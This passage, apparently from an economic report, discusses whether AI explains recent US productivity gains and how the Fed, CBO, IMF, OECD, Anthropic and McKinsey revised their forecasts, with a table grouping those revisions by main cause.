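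Federal Reserve officials have been reluctant to credit AI with the recent rise in American productivity. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Fed, suggested that technology that firms adopted during the pandemic might explain it, according to Continuum Economics. Fed staff and Vice Chair Philip Jefferson expected most of AI's productivity gains to come in the future. Much of the rise came before most firms used AI, which supports their caution.

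A budget office that extrapolates from recent productivity might raise its forecast without considering AI. The US Congressional Budget Office cut its forecast in 2017 after years of slow growth, and productivity has since risen above the level it projected in 2020. A forecaster who gave that overshoot as much weight as the earlier slowdown would now expect faster growth, whatever the cause. Such a revision would be weak evidence about AI's effect, and if AI did cause some of the overshoot, adding a separate AI effect would count part of the gain twice.

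The table groups the changes by their main cause. The rows for new capability and measured productivity use older revisions as examples.

| Main cause | Institution and quantity | Old figure | New figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, with other causes | IMF, world growth in 2026 | 3.1% (October 2025) | 3.3% (January 2026) |
| Investment | IMF, Korean growth in 2026 | 1.9% (April 2026) | 2.6% (July 2026) |
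| Investment | IMF, world growth in 2026 | 3.0% (July 2026) | 3.1% (October 2026) |
| New adoption assumptions | OECD, AI's effect on US labour productivity growth | 0.4 to 0.9 pp a year (2024) | 0.4 to 1.3 pp a year (2025) |
| Different model | Anthropic, AI's effect on US labour productivity growth | 1.8 pp a year (November 2025) | 0.6 to 1.2 pp a year after adjustments (January 2026) |
| New capability | McKinsey, year when half of working time is automated | 2053 (earlier modelling) | 2045 (2023) |
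| Measured productivity | Congressional Budget Office, US labour productivity growth | 1.8% a year (2016) | 1.5% a year (2017) |
| War, not AI | IMF, world growth in 2026 | 3.4% (before the war) | 3.1% (April 2026) |
| No change | IMF, top of its range for AI's effect on world growth | 0.8 pp a year (2024) | 0.8 pp a year (January 2026) |
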